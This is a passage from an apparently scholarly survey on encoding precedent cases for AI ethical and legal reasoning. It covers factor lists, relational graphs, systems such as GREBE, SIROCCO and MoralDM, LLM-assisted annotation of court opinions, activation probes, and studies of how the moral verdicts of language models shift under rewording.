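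The models also tended to reason longer when they got the answer wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect unfocused reasoning, but harder questions could explain both the length and the errors.

Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A designer whose cases are already encoded as factors in a hierarchy can use the solver regardless, since it applies the definitions without error.

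## Recording who did what to whom

A factor hierarchy can't restore a detail that its base-level factors leave out. Suppose an encoding has the propositions "someone made a promise", "someone gave a warning" and "someone injured another person". In one incident, Dev promises his neighbor Ana to take down her dead tree and warns her to stay out of the yard. She walks in anyway, and a branch he has just cut hits her. In another, Dev makes the same promise but warns Ana to stay out only after the branch hits her. A panel could reasonably rule that Dev owes Ana her medical costs only in the second incident, because the warning came too late. All three propositions are true in both incidents, so this is a collision.

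The code would also stay the same if Dev had warned Ana's brother instead of Ana. If each of the three acts is done by one person to another in a group of three, there are 6 ways to fill the roles of each act, or 216 ways for all three acts. The acts can happen in 6 orders, so a single code covers 1,296 incidents. Even if we count incidents that differ only by swapping names as the same, 216 remain.

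Writing roles into the propositions, as with the surgeon's patient, works only if the designer knows in advance which roles matter. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a system for the *actio pauliana*, a rule of Dutch insolvency law that lets a trustee undo certain acts that harmed a bankrupt debtor's creditors. One of the system's true-or-false inputs is whether the debtor performed the act. The system also stores the dates of the act and the bankruptcy, which give their order. This is much less work than building a graph. It works because the law specifies whose act matters and which two events to compare, whereas an ethics board that hears about unfamiliar conflicts doesn't know in advance which roles and events will matter.

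### Naming events and filling their roles

Karl Branting's GREBE, the program for Texas workers' compensation law mentioned earlier, gives each event or relationship a name and then records who or what fills each role in it. Branting (1992), in *A Case-Based Approach to Problem Formulation*, uses the case of Stanley, who directed a surveying crew at a construction site. The encoding begins with three links:

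- Stanley's employment → *employee* → Stanley
- Stanley's employment → *employer* → Tower Construction Company
- Stanley's employment → *had duties* → directing the surveying crew

The encoder can attach any number of further facts to the employment without changing these links. Stanley also made architectural charts at home and set his own hours there. One day, after working at home, he had an accident while driving to the site. He is entitled to compensation if the drive counts as an activity related to his employment.

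The graph has a single node for Stanley's home, where he makes the charts and where the drive began. The propositions "the employee works in a private home" and "the employee was driving from a private home" would also be true if he had been driving from his sister's house. The shared node makes his case resemble that of Meyer, a real estate broker who was injured while traveling between the office and a home where the broker did part of the job.

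*Rules and Precedents as Complementary Warrants* (Branting and Porter, 1991) reports that GREBE performed well compared with law students on 18 hypothetical cases. Branting attributes much of this performance to the representation, but GREBE also reasoned with rules, and a comparison with students can't separate the two contributions.

### Why graphs are expensive to compare

Comparing two lists of factors is easy because "the defendant bribed an employee" means the same thing in every case. To compare two graphs, a program first has to work out who corresponds to whom, such as whether Stanley is the counterpart of Meyer or of Meyer's client. If each of two cases has *n* people, objects and events, there are *n*! ways to pair them one to one. That is 120 for 5 items, about 3.6 million for 10 and about 1.3 trillion for 15.

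Labels rule out most of these pairings, since a person shouldn't correspond to a construction site. But finding one graph inside another is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every input. Practical programs therefore return a good match that may not be the best one, and they are designed to avoid matching against every stored case.

### SIROCCO

Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren applied structured encodings to practical ethics in the 1990s. Their program Truth-Teller compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, like the one about Rosa's fall, and pointed out morally relevant similarities and differences. They then built SIROCCO for engineering ethics, using published opinions of the review board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. SIROCCO stores each case as a chronology, which lists the events in order and the people involved in each.

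The program also addresses the vagueness of the principles that such boards cite. An engineer must "hold paramount" the safety of the public, but no one can write down exactly which acts violate this duty. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, proposes to define principles *extensionally*, by their instances. When a board explains a decision, it often links a principle to particular facts, such as an engineer's silence after finding a defect. Links collected from many opinions show what the principle means in practice. They also give the encoder a reason to keep the facts that a board relied on.

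Retrieval goes from a cheap comparison to an expensive one:

1. An analyst writes the new case as a chronology, using SIROCCO's limited vocabulary.
2. A fast filter compares the new case with the stored cases and keeps the most promising.
3. A slower structural match looks for a way to pair the people and events of the new case with those of each remaining case, so that the relations between them also correspond.
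4. SIROCCO uses the matches and the experts' links to suggest principles and past cases that may be relevant.

The incidents with Dev and Ana show why both comparisons are useful. Suppose a filter counts the events of each type, multiplies each count for the new case by the matching count for the stored case, and adds the products. If the new case has one promise, one warning and one injury, both incidents score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, whatever the order of events. A stored case with one promise and nothing else scores 1, so the filter can drop it. The structural match then gives a higher score to the incident in which the warning came at the same point as in the new case.

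The filter misses whatever a list of propositions misses, and a structural match can't recover a case the filter has dropped. If one analyst writes "assured" where another wrote "promised", the best precedent may lose a point and never reach the structural match. In *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, McLaren and Ashley (1999) describe a web tool they built to make encodings more consistent, and an experiment on how sensitive the filter is to small variations in a case's description.

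McLaren's main experiment compared SIROCCO with a version of itself that couldn't use the experts' links. The full program better predicted which principles and past cases were relevant to new cases, and it also outperformed a full-text search program. *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* (McLaren and Ashley, 2000) had reported the same advantage over competing methods. These results support recording which facts a board tied to which principle. They don't show whether the chronologies lead to better verdicts, because SIROCCO doesn't give verdicts.

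Its most direct successor is *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026), which works on opinions from the same board and divides each case into nine kinds of component, including roles, obligations, actions and events. In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, Rauch and Weber (2027) tested retrieval on 119 cases. Methods that used the components recovered the precedents that the board had cited at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection. They also did better than comparing sections of text by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning.

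A random list of 10 of the other 118 cases would contain about 8.5% of the cited precedents on average, so a score of 3 to 8 times chance would be 25% to 68%, which can still be modest. ProEthica embeds each component separately, so its score may depend more on whether two cases involve similar obligations than on who owed them to whom. If so, the result is better evidence for sorting a case into components than for matching graphs.

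Experiments on retrieving court cases provide some evidence that graphs help. *A Reproducibility Study of Graph-Based Legal Case Retrieval* (2025) tested several methods on data from COLIEE, a competition in legal information processing. On the 2022 data, CaseGNN, which represents cases as graphs, placed 42.8% of the relevant cases in its top five results, compared with 22.3% for the text-based PromptCase. CaseGNN also trains a neural network on its graphs, so not all of the difference is due to the representation.

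### Matching against generalized cases

The structure of an act can matter even when its consequences are the same. Suppose a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In one scenario, someone can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the other, someone can throw a guest onto the bomb, which will kill that guest and save the nine. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) takes this pair from a psychology study whose participants generally accepted throwing the bomb but not throwing the guest. "Someone throws something", "one guest dies" and "nine guests survive" are true of both scenarios, so these propositions alone cannot distinguish them.

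The usual explanation is the *principle of double effect*, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids harm as a means of preventing it. The death on the patio does nothing to save the nine, but the guest's body on the bomb saves them.

MoralDM, a program that Morteza Dehghani and colleagues published in 2008, combined rules with analogies to solved dilemmas. Its matching program, the Structure Mapping Engine, pairs the elements of two cases so that their relations line up. If the solved case contains a fact with no counterpart in the new one, the engine proposes that fact as an inference about the new case, which is how a solution carries over. MoralDM matched each new dilemma against every stored case and chose the answer that most of the matches gave, but it followed its rules when they conflicted with the analogies.

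Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus replaced this exhaustive search with a filter like the one above, which passes at most three candidates to the matching engine. They also let the program merge similar cases into *generalized cases*, which replace specific people and things with abstract ones. Each fact in a generalized case has a probability equal to the share of merged cases that contain it. If three cases merge and only one involves a bomb, the fact that there is a bomb gets a probability of 1/3. The matching engine ignores facts below a fixed cutoff, so details found in few of the merged cases no longer affect the match.

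The test used eight dilemmas in four pairs of easily confused cases, like the two bomb scenarios. For each dilemma, Blass and Forbus trained the program on every non-empty subset of the other seven, 127 training sets in all. Each dilemma had at most three useful precedents and four misleading ones.

Matching against generalized cases was exactly as accurate as matching against every individual case, and both methods solved all eight dilemmas when they had the other seven to learn from. The original MoralDM reached at most 75% accuracy on the same dilemmas. With five to seven stored cases, filtering the individual cases without merging them was less accurate. Blass and Forbus think surface details, such as whether the danger came from a bomb or a trolley, caused filtering errors, and that merging removed those details. With four or fewer cases, the choice of method made no significant difference.

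Accuracy here means the share of dilemmas that the program answered. It could fail to answer but couldn't answer wrongly, because a consistency check rejected any match that implied something known to be false. Before any matching, hand-written rules determined whether each act used a harm as a means, and the program stored the answer as an explicit fact, so the test doesn't show that the program discovered double effect from the structure alone. A list with that one fact would separate the scenarios in every pair, though the structured description was still useful for deriving it.

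With seven stored cases, exhaustive matching is also practical, so the savings would matter only in a much larger collection. There, merging could cause a new problem, because it drops rare facts and a rare fact may be the reason for an exception. If 1 of 20 merged promise-breaking cases involved a promise made under threat, the threat would have a probability of 5% and would probably fall below the cutoff.

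### From forced outcomes to presumptive arguments

Blass and Forbus observe that generalized cases behave like "pseudo-rules". More recent work at Northwestern University, where both were based, stores the norms themselves. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) uses *norm frames*, which have separate slots for the evaluation, the behavior and the context. "You should not eat in the library" is stored as prohibited (evaluation), eating (behavior) and being in the library (context). Olson used 105 sentences to test a program that builds such frames.

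A norm frame is much smaller than a case graph, and two frames are easy to compare slot by slot. But a frame doesn't record a specific incident, so if someone with diabetes needs to eat in the library, nobody can look up whether the original speaker had such a person in mind. Frames can also conflict. Olson's dissertation includes a *defeasible* calculus (one whose conclusions new information can overturn) for resolving conflicts between a speaker's statements.

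Precedents can work this way too. The result model is hard to apply to graphs because there is no obvious way to say that one graph is at least as strong as another. Two graphs usually match only in part, and a partial match is a reason to treat the cases alike, though other reasons may defeat it. SIROCCO left people to weigh these reasons. Its purpose was to assist human decisions, as Rauch (2025) notes in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*.

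*Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics*, from July 2026, proposes a logic for the weighing. It assumes that precedents in ethics inform arguments without strictly constraining the verdict. A sequent calculus, a set of rules for deriving one statement from others, generates presumptive arguments from the precedents. To decide which arguments to accept, the model uses a method introduced by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, which represents arguments as points and attacks between them as arrows. In the most cautious version, we accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject whatever those arguments attack, and repeat.

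Take Rosa's fall, and suppose the stored cases supply two arguments:

- *A*: the robot may keep the secret, because a panel let another robot respect a lucid patient's request.
- *B*: the robot must tell Karin, because a panel required another robot to inform a relative who asked about an injury.

*A* and *B* attack each other, so the cautious method accepts neither. Suppose we add an argument *C*, that Rosa hit her head and may not be lucid. *C* attacks *A* and nothing attacks *C*, so we accept *C*, reject *A* and accept *B*. If a doctor then rules out a head injury, that finding defeats *C*, and the choice between *A* and *B* is open again.

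The difference between ethics and law may be smaller than this suggests. Verheij (2017), in *Formalizing Arguments, Rules and Cases*, regards legal reasoning from cases as defeasible too, since a better match can override a matching case. The 2021 volume of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* gives an example with CATO's factors, in which the argument that a defendant should win because the product is reverse-engineerable is only presumptive. The argument rests on the *Yokana* case, but in *American Precision* the plaintiff won despite that factor, because the defendant also knew that the information was confidential. The argument from both factors to a win for the plaintiff is conclusive in this model. A designer can therefore use presumptive arguments with a plain list of factors, without a graph.

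### Two encoders, two graphs

The main practical obstacle to relational encodings has been the work of producing them. GREBE's test cases contained 89 propositions on average, and someone had to enter each by hand. Entering a case typically took several orders of magnitude longer than running the program, and the encoding often needed extensive debugging. Branting concludes that the difficulty of entering cases, rather than of reasoning about them, kept GREBE out of practical use.

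His research group also noticed that different people often encoded identical facts differently. One encoder might write that Dev injured Ana, and another that Dev cut a branch and the branch injured Ana. Both are correct, but they contain different links. One situation has received two codes, the reverse of a collision, so a matching program may fail to match a precedent to an identical case.

Extra detail gives encoders more opportunities to disagree. If two people agreed on each item 95% of the time, independently, they would produce identical lists of 26 factors in about 26% of cases, but identical sets of 89 propositions in only 1%. A program that accepts partial matches can tolerate some of these differences. Roles are also harder to assign consistently when the grid of roles is finer, and *A Conceptual, Case-Relation Representation* uses a grid of 28 to encode contract cases.

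Branting's remedy was to build new cases out of old ones. The user enters a few facts, the program finds the most similar stored case and substitutes the new names, and the user corrects the result. For Stanley's case, the user typed 9 propositions. A prototypical work case supplied 14 more and the Meyer case another 11, of which the user deleted 2. The finished encoding had 32 propositions and took minutes, while the earlier manual version had 51 and took hours. Reuse also makes encodings more consistent, because the new case inherits the wording of the old ones.

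But part of the saving came from leaving out facts that didn't contribute to the match with Meyer. That is risky if a court might distinguish Meyer, because the omitted facts may include the ones that make Stanley's case different. The encoder would be deciding which facts to keep after the program had already suggested which precedent controls.

In ProEthica, a language model drafts the encoding and a person reviews it. For one opinion about an engineer's use of AI, the draft contained more than 130 components, as well as 12 links for the order of events and 6 causal chains. The reviewer changed five definitions, approved three new categories and corrected one causal chain.

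## Getting from the text of a case to its encoding

Every model described so far needs cases that somebody has already read and encoded. If the reader misses or misreads a detail during factor ascription, the later steps can't recover it. The work of encoding cases by hand kept GREBE out of practical use. It also slowed the development of other case-based legal systems, according to Brüninghaus and Ashley's *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*.

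Researchers have documented this encoding process well for one kind of US case. Police officers who stop a driver for a traffic violation may hold the car until a drug-sniffing dog arrives only if they have *reasonable suspicion* that the car contains drugs. A court later decides whether the officers' observations, taken together, justified the suspicion.

### Defining factors and measuring agreement

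Gray, Savelka and colleagues, in *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors* (2022), encoded 211 of these opinions by hand:

1. Legal experts drew up 19 factors, such as unusual travel plans, from their litigation experience and from reading hundreds of opinions. A glossary described each factor and gave examples.
2. Six law students and a recent graduate trained for 10 to 15 hours. They annotated one opinion together and then five on their own, and an expert corrected their mistakes.
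3. At least two of them read each opinion and labeled every sentence that described a factor present in the case. They had an "other" label for suspicious facts that fit no definition, which can reveal gaps in the list.
4. In the first 100 cases, the annotators had to discuss their disagreements, and they kept both labels if they couldn't settle one. A legal professional then made the final decision.

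The annotators worked for two months and cost several thousand dollars.

The usual measure of agreement between annotators is Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Chance agreement is high here because about 90% of the sentences describe no factor. If two people each label a random 10% of sentences as describing a factor, they agree on whether there is a factor in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of sentences. Two annotators who agree on 90% therefore get a κ of only 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

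Average agreement between annotators (κ) rose from 0.54 for the first 100 cases to 0.60 for the second 100, which Gray and colleagues credit to practice and correction. A higher κ means that annotators apply the definitions more uniformly, but they may still share a mistake. For example, the human annotators overlooked the sentence "I don't have to let you search", which a language model trained on their labels correctly identified as a refusal of consent.

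That model, a version of RoBERTa, had trouble with rare factors. It missed all 12 test sentences about signs of hard travel, suspicious communication devices and expensive vehicles. The model also missed a sentence saying that "it" was commonly used to transport contraband, because "it" referred to a road identified only in the previous sentence.

In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), Gray, Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-4 nearly the same written guidelines as the human annotators. They also measured agreement on whole cases, dividing the number of factors both readers found by the number at least one found. This figure is more useful for an encoding, which records only whether a factor is present somewhere in the case.

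| Compared with a legal expert | Sentences labeled alike | κ | Overlap of factors per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 80% | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Law students alone | 91% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Law students who saw GPT-4's labels | 90% | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The students said the suggestions sped up their work. The gain in overlap may be due to chance, since the conditions used different cases, with at most 30 in each. Even at an overlap of 0.8, one reader may have found five factors and the other only four of those five. Under the result model, the fifth factor can determine whether a precedent binds.

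### How broad to make "nervous behavior"

Nervousness is one of the most common factors in these opinions, and the researchers have defined it in several ways. The 2022 list had one factor for looking nervous and another for behaving nervously, which the 2023 list combined. Suppose a court upheld a stop in which the driver's hands shook (looking nervous), and the driver in a new case paced up and down instead (behaving nervously). Under the result model, the precedent doesn't bind if these are separate factors, because the new case lacks the factor the earlier court relied on. It may bind if they are combined, because both cases then have the same factor.

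A definition can also be too broad. In a later experiment by the same group, one definition, "Nervous Behavior and Evasive Answers", covers sweating, shaking, avoiding eye contact and changing one's story. A trembling driver with a consistent story gets the same code as a calm driver who contradicts himself. This is likely to cause collisions, because courts have repeatedly held that nervousness means little by itself. The experts' list has a separate factor for suspicious or inconsistent answers.

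A definition that is too narrow, such as "sweats heavily and avoids eye contact", would fit few drivers and seldom link one case to another. A language model in the same experiment proposed "Unusual or Suspicious Behavior in a High Crime Neighborhood", which excludes the same behavior elsewhere. It also proposed "Unusual Behavior", which could cover almost anything.

A definition is probably too broad if it covers two facts that courts treat differently. If courts treat two factors alike wherever they appear, the designer can probably merge them.

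Even with the right breadth, annotators have to decide how much nervousness is unusual, because most people are a little nervous when the police stop them. They also have to ignore passages that discuss nervousness without reporting it. A deputy's testimony in one opinion that a Mr. Powell seemed "excessively nervous" throughout the stop counts, but a remark that law-abiding citizens also get nervous around the police doesn't, although it uses much the same words.

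### Factor lists drafted by language models

A third study, *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a language model could write the list of factors itself. It used 173 opinions on reasonable suspicion (174 in the preprint). GPT-4 first picked out the paragraphs with each court's analysis and conclusion. In a check on 103 cases, these paragraphs contained on average 97% of the factors found in the paragraphs an expert had chosen.

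GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 then each read 50 of these extracts, ten at a time, and proposed factors. Their instructions defined a factor and gave one example, from trade-secret law. This produced a rough list with many overlaps. In one version, a person new to this area of law refined the list after reading three cases. In another, a model refined it under the same instructions.

To compare the lists, the researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3 mark which factors each opinion contained. They trained two statistical methods, elastic net and random forest, to predict the verdict from those factors alone. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which measure how closely the predictions match the verdicts. A perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. Always predicting that the court found suspicion also scores 0, although it would be right in 71% of the cases.

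| Who wrote the list | Who found the factors in each case | Elastic net | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Experts | Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Experts | GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| A person refining a model's draft | Llama 3 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| A person refining a model's draft | GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Models alone | Llama 3 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Models alone | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.20 |

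When models found the factors in each case, the experts' list averaged 0.47, the person's 0.41 and the fully automatic lists 0.22, although the automatic list did slightly better than the experts' list with GPT-4o and elastic net. On the experts' list, using GPT-4o instead of Llama 3 lowered the score by 0.20 with either prediction method, so a good list can't make up for poor ascription.

The differences between individual scores are less certain than they look, because the researchers tested on only a fifth of the cases, about 35. Suppose the courts found suspicion in 25 of these cases and not in the other 10. A predictor that gets 22 of the 25 and 6 of the 10 right scores 0.50. Getting one more of the 10 right would raise its score to 0.58.

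Every list that started from a model's draft contained false factors. One was the officer's training and experience, which courts often mention. This background helps a judge decide whether to believe the officer, but it isn't a reason to suspect the driver. Another was the dog's reaction to the car, which can't justify a detention that began before the dog arrived. The person who refined the draft kept such entries, so catching them requires some knowledge of the law.

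Llama's output also included a factor that the experts had not listed, the use of disguise or deception. It came from a Pennsylvania case in which two boxes in a car were wrapped in Christmas paper, and a trooper testified that smugglers do this around the holidays to blend in. The researchers hadn't noticed the passage. Whether disguise or deception should be its own factor depends on whether other judges have relied on anything similar. Even an imperfect model can help researchers find gaps in an expert's list.

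### What newer models can extract

These models are now old, and later results on related tasks are much better. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a language model read appeal decisions and extracted whether the father got custody of a child. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that were right with the share of right answers that it found, was 0.94 to 0.95 in three runs, compared with 0.91 for human annotators. The humans often struggled to keep track of the people involved and references to earlier rulings. But the model was extracting an outcome that courts announce, and a court may never state outright that a company's security was adequate.

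In Zhang and Ashley's 2026 study of CATO's factors, one language model wrote short passages, a second checked each passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. People who checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels agreed with the labels on 217. This suggests that current models can apply CATO's definitions to clear, simple facts. It doesn't show how they handle doubtful facts, because the researchers discarded every passage whose intended factor the models couldn't confirm. A real opinion may also spread the evidence for a factor over many pages and report both sides' versions of it.

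### Factors inside a model's activations

Zhang and Ashley wrote these passages to find out whether information about factors is present inside language models. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The researchers averaged these numbers over a passage and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the averages, to detect each factor. The three models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, all small by current standards.

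They scored the probes by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the factor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Suppose three passages have the factor and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four lack it and score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 12 ways to pair a passage that has the factor with one that lacks it. Only the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

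The probes' AUC on held-out passages was between 0.998 and 1.000 for all 26 factors in all three models, at the best of the three layers tested. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations as a combination of tens of thousands of learned features, few of them active at a time. The best single feature for each factor had an AUC of 0.86 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96 or 0.97 depending on the model. Five randomly chosen features together averaged about 0.55.

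A single feature is less useful for encoding cases than these numbers make it seem. The test set has about 135 passages with any given factor and roughly 3,800 without it. With an AUC of 0.96, a passage that has the factor ranks, on average, below 4% of those that don't, or about 150 passages. With an AUC of 0.998, it ranks below about 8. At 0.96, a threshold low enough to catch most of the real instances could produce more false ones than real ones.

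Features can also blur legal distinctions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best detector both of information that could be reverse-engineered and of information that the defendant had reverse-engineered. The first fact bears on whether the secret was valuable, and the second on whether the defendant used improper means.

The probes' scores don't show that the models grasp the concepts behind the factors, because a classifier given only words and word pairs did nearly as well. A model wrote each passage, two to four sentences long, to express a particular factor, so the vocabulary alone was usually enough to identify it. The results don't show that the models lack the concepts either, because such an easy test can't distinguish understanding from word recognition.

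A harder test would keep the words and change the legal facts. Zhang and Ashley suggest passages where someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures. A probe that responded to the factor itself would give such a passage a low score, while one that responded to words like "password" would not. Zhang and Ashley also propose suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the model's answers change, since a model may contain information that it doesn't use.

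### When ascription is a legal judgment

So far, this procedure has treated the experts' labels as the right answers. That is reasonable for a factor like "the parties signed a noncompetition agreement", but other factors need an interpretation that a court might dispute. In the definition Zhang and colleagues list, CATO's bribery factor applies when the defendant paid the plaintiff's former employee to change jobs, apparently to get the plaintiff's information. Even if the payment is on record, somebody has to infer its purpose.

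Ascription precedents, like *Pierson v. Post* on possession, may govern whether a factor applies. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* sets out four ways to argue that a factor applies: from the ordinary meaning of the words, by analogy with an earlier case, from a threshold, or from a trade-off between two quantities. Each argument has standard objections. Even an argument from ordinary meaning can have exceptions, for example when a company disclosed its secret in negotiations that the defendant entered under false pretenses.

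The paper's example of an analogy starts from *Space Aero*, where the defendant had learned the information as the plaintiff's employee and therefore counted as knowing that it was confidential. Suppose a new defendant learned it while working for the plaintiff's subcontractor. The plaintiff can argue that the two jobs are similar in the relevant way, and the defendant can reply that a subcontractor's employee has no direct relationship with the owner of the secret. An annotator who ticks "knew the information was confidential" has accepted the plaintiff's argument, perhaps without noticing that the point was open to dispute.

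Thresholds raise the same problem. In *National Rejectors*, the plaintiff had sent drawings to about 100 outsiders without restrictions, and the court counted this in the defendant's favor. A plaintiff who sent drawings to 150 can hardly deny that the factor applies, but the precedent doesn't settle whether it applies to one who sent them to 90. The annotator therefore has to face the disputed question of how to record degrees.

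If the law is unsettled, two trained annotators may disagree and both be reasonable, so a low κ doesn't necessarily mean that either was careless. Making them agree produces a more consistent case base but hides an open legal question. Having a language model judge the full text would remove the need for a list of factors, but the legal question would still be open.

Rigoni (2024), in *Toward representing interpretation in factor-based models of precedent*, proposes keeping several reasonable interpretations of a precedent and treating an outcome as forced only if all of them require it. Suppose a plaintiff who had taken security measures won, although the product was reverse-engineerable. The defendant had hired the plaintiff's engineer at twice the market salary, which one reader counts as bribery and another doesn't. A second case has the same other factors but no bribery or anything like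 it. Under the result model, the precedent forces a win for the second plaintiff only if the salary was not bribery, because otherwise the first plaintiff had an extra factor in their favor. Because the readings disagree, Rigoni's approach leaves the second case open. If the second defendant had plainly bribed someone, both readings would force a win for the plaintiff, and nobody would need to decide how to classify the salary.

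This approach saves work when the readings agree, but *k* disputed factors can give a single case up to 2ᵏ readings, and someone still has to decide which are reasonable. Marking the disputed factors takes less work and lets a later reader go back to the facts and reconsider those factors.

### A checklist of errors

Some errors are visible in the text, while others appear only when the system compares cases. An especially easy mistake is to infer a fact from the verdict, because most annotators read opinions that state who won.

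| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missed factor | The annotator overlooks a driver's refusal to allow a search. | A second reader finds it. If the factor favored the winner, the precedent binds too many cases. If it favored the loser, the precedent binds too few. |
| Wrong side | The annotator records inadequate security measures as a point for the plaintiff. | A side loses to seemingly weaker opposition, or decisions contradict each other, and correcting the factor fixes the problem. |
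| Fact inferred from the verdict | The annotator marks security as adequate because the plaintiff won. | Readers who see the opinion without its conclusion mark the factor less often. Predictions are worse for pending cases than for decided ones. |
| Fact from another case | The annotator records nervousness because the court discusses it in general. | The supporting sentence names other people or stands next to a citation. |
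| False factor | The list includes the officer's training. | Courts mention it often but don't count it for or against the driver. |
| Definition too broad | Nervousness and inconsistent answers share a factor. | Cases with the same code get opposite verdicts, and the opinions explain the difference. |
| Definition too narrow | The factor covers suspicious behavior only in high-crime areas. | The factor appears in very few cases, although courts treat similar facts elsewhere the same way. |
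| Unsettled interpretation | A subcontractor's employee learns the secret. | Trained readers still disagree after discussing the definition and the facts. |

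## Leaving the case as text for a language model to judge

Most of the errors in that checklist arise when someone turns a text into a list of factors. A designer can avoid this by storing each case as prose and asking a language model whether a new case is similar enough to deserve the same verdict. For Rosa's fall, the model would read the paragraph about the kitchen, the bruise and Karin's call alongside accounts of other robots and secrets, and answer without using such a list.

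Text keeps everything someone wrote down, so nobody has to decide in advance whether Karin's remarks about nursing homes matter. Collisions almost disappear, because two real cases rarely have the same wording.

In exchange, the designer gives up a fixed list of what may count. A program that compares CATO's factors ignores a party's accent, while a language model may respond to anything in the text. The designer also gives up a comparison that an auditor can recheck by hand, because the auditor can only ask the model again and may get a different answer.

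When cases are left as text, the same incident often has several different encodings, the reverse of a collision, because people can describe it in many ways. If a model gives different verdicts on two accurate accounts of the incident, the outcome depends on who wrote the account.

### A repository of precedents for AI systems

Feng, Chen and colleagues, in *Case Repositories*, propose using prose precedents to guide AI systems. A case in their scheme is a question that someone might ask an AI system, and the verdict is the kind of response that would be appropriate. They intend this to complement methods that train a model on written principles. Their example is legal advice, and the process has four steps:

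1. The researchers collect *seed cases* from online communities. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of US users sells user data, runs ads and asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
2. Experts discuss which responses would be appropriate and what this depends on. In August 2023, 20 legal experts in six workshops considered five kinds of response, such as refusing, giving general advice and asking a follow-up question. For the game company, the features they considered important included where it operates, whether minors play and whether the ad providers also collect data.
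3. A language model rewrites the seed case by varying one of these features. For the ad providers, it wrote three versions, in which they collect nothing, collect data separately, or collect data and share it with the company.
4. In the proposed last step, members of the public judge which responses suit each version and improve the unclear ones. An AI system can then use the judged cases as precedents.

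The third step brings back a list of features. The three versions are in effect three values of a dimension, and five features with three values each would allow 3⁵ = 243 versions of the game company's question. But the list only determines which cases get written, and the cases are still prose, so a model that consults them may rely on any other difference between them. The three published versions already have such differences. One mentions millions of users, as the seed case does, while the others mention only "a wide user base" and "a large footprint". If people judged these versions differently, the reason could be the ad providers or the apparent size of the company.

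*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) assesses the proposal using legal theory. Caputo, who has since begun working with the team, sees an advantage over abstract principles, because a model told to be fair has to fill in the meaning of "fair" from its training data, whereas decided cases show what the people who chose them mean by it. But Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are similar and different in infinitely many ways. The repository doesn't specify which similarities matter, so nobody can fully predict how a model will extend the precedents.

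Caputo also objects that letting experts choose the features leaves out the views of groups not represented among the experts. He proposes that the public choose principles, a language model write cases to test them, and people judge the cases. If people who started from different principles agree on a verdict, their agreement can guide later decisions.

This would make more features vary across the cases, but a model could still generalize from some other feature. Caputo adds that showing a model the relevant features by example alone could require cases covering almost every possibility. When he drafted the essay in spring 2024, nobody had yet used such a repository to train a model. The best evidence on the problem comes from experiments that give a model several versions of one case and check whether the verdict changes.

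### One dilemma in many wordings

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways, with instructions to preserve the central conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all 100 preserved it. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all now old) then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

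The researchers also varied the instructions. The last three rows of the table give results for 100 of the original posts.

| What changed | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| A minor detail | The weather was unusually warm. | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark | Friends say the narrator did the right thing. | 10.8% |
| The point of view | The story is in the third person. | 24.3% |
| The order of the answer | The explanation comes before the verdict. | 22.8% |
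| The place of the instructions | They are in a separate system message. | 22.5% |
| The instructions themselves | The model gets only the post. | 55.0% |

Some of these changes are noise. On average, three runs on the same original post did not all agree 8.3% of the time, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that minor details have little effect of their own. This comparison somewhat overstates the noise. When two runs agree and one differs, a fourth run will usually match the majority, so repeating the question would change roughly 3% to 6% of the verdicts. Minor details probably account for a few of the changes.

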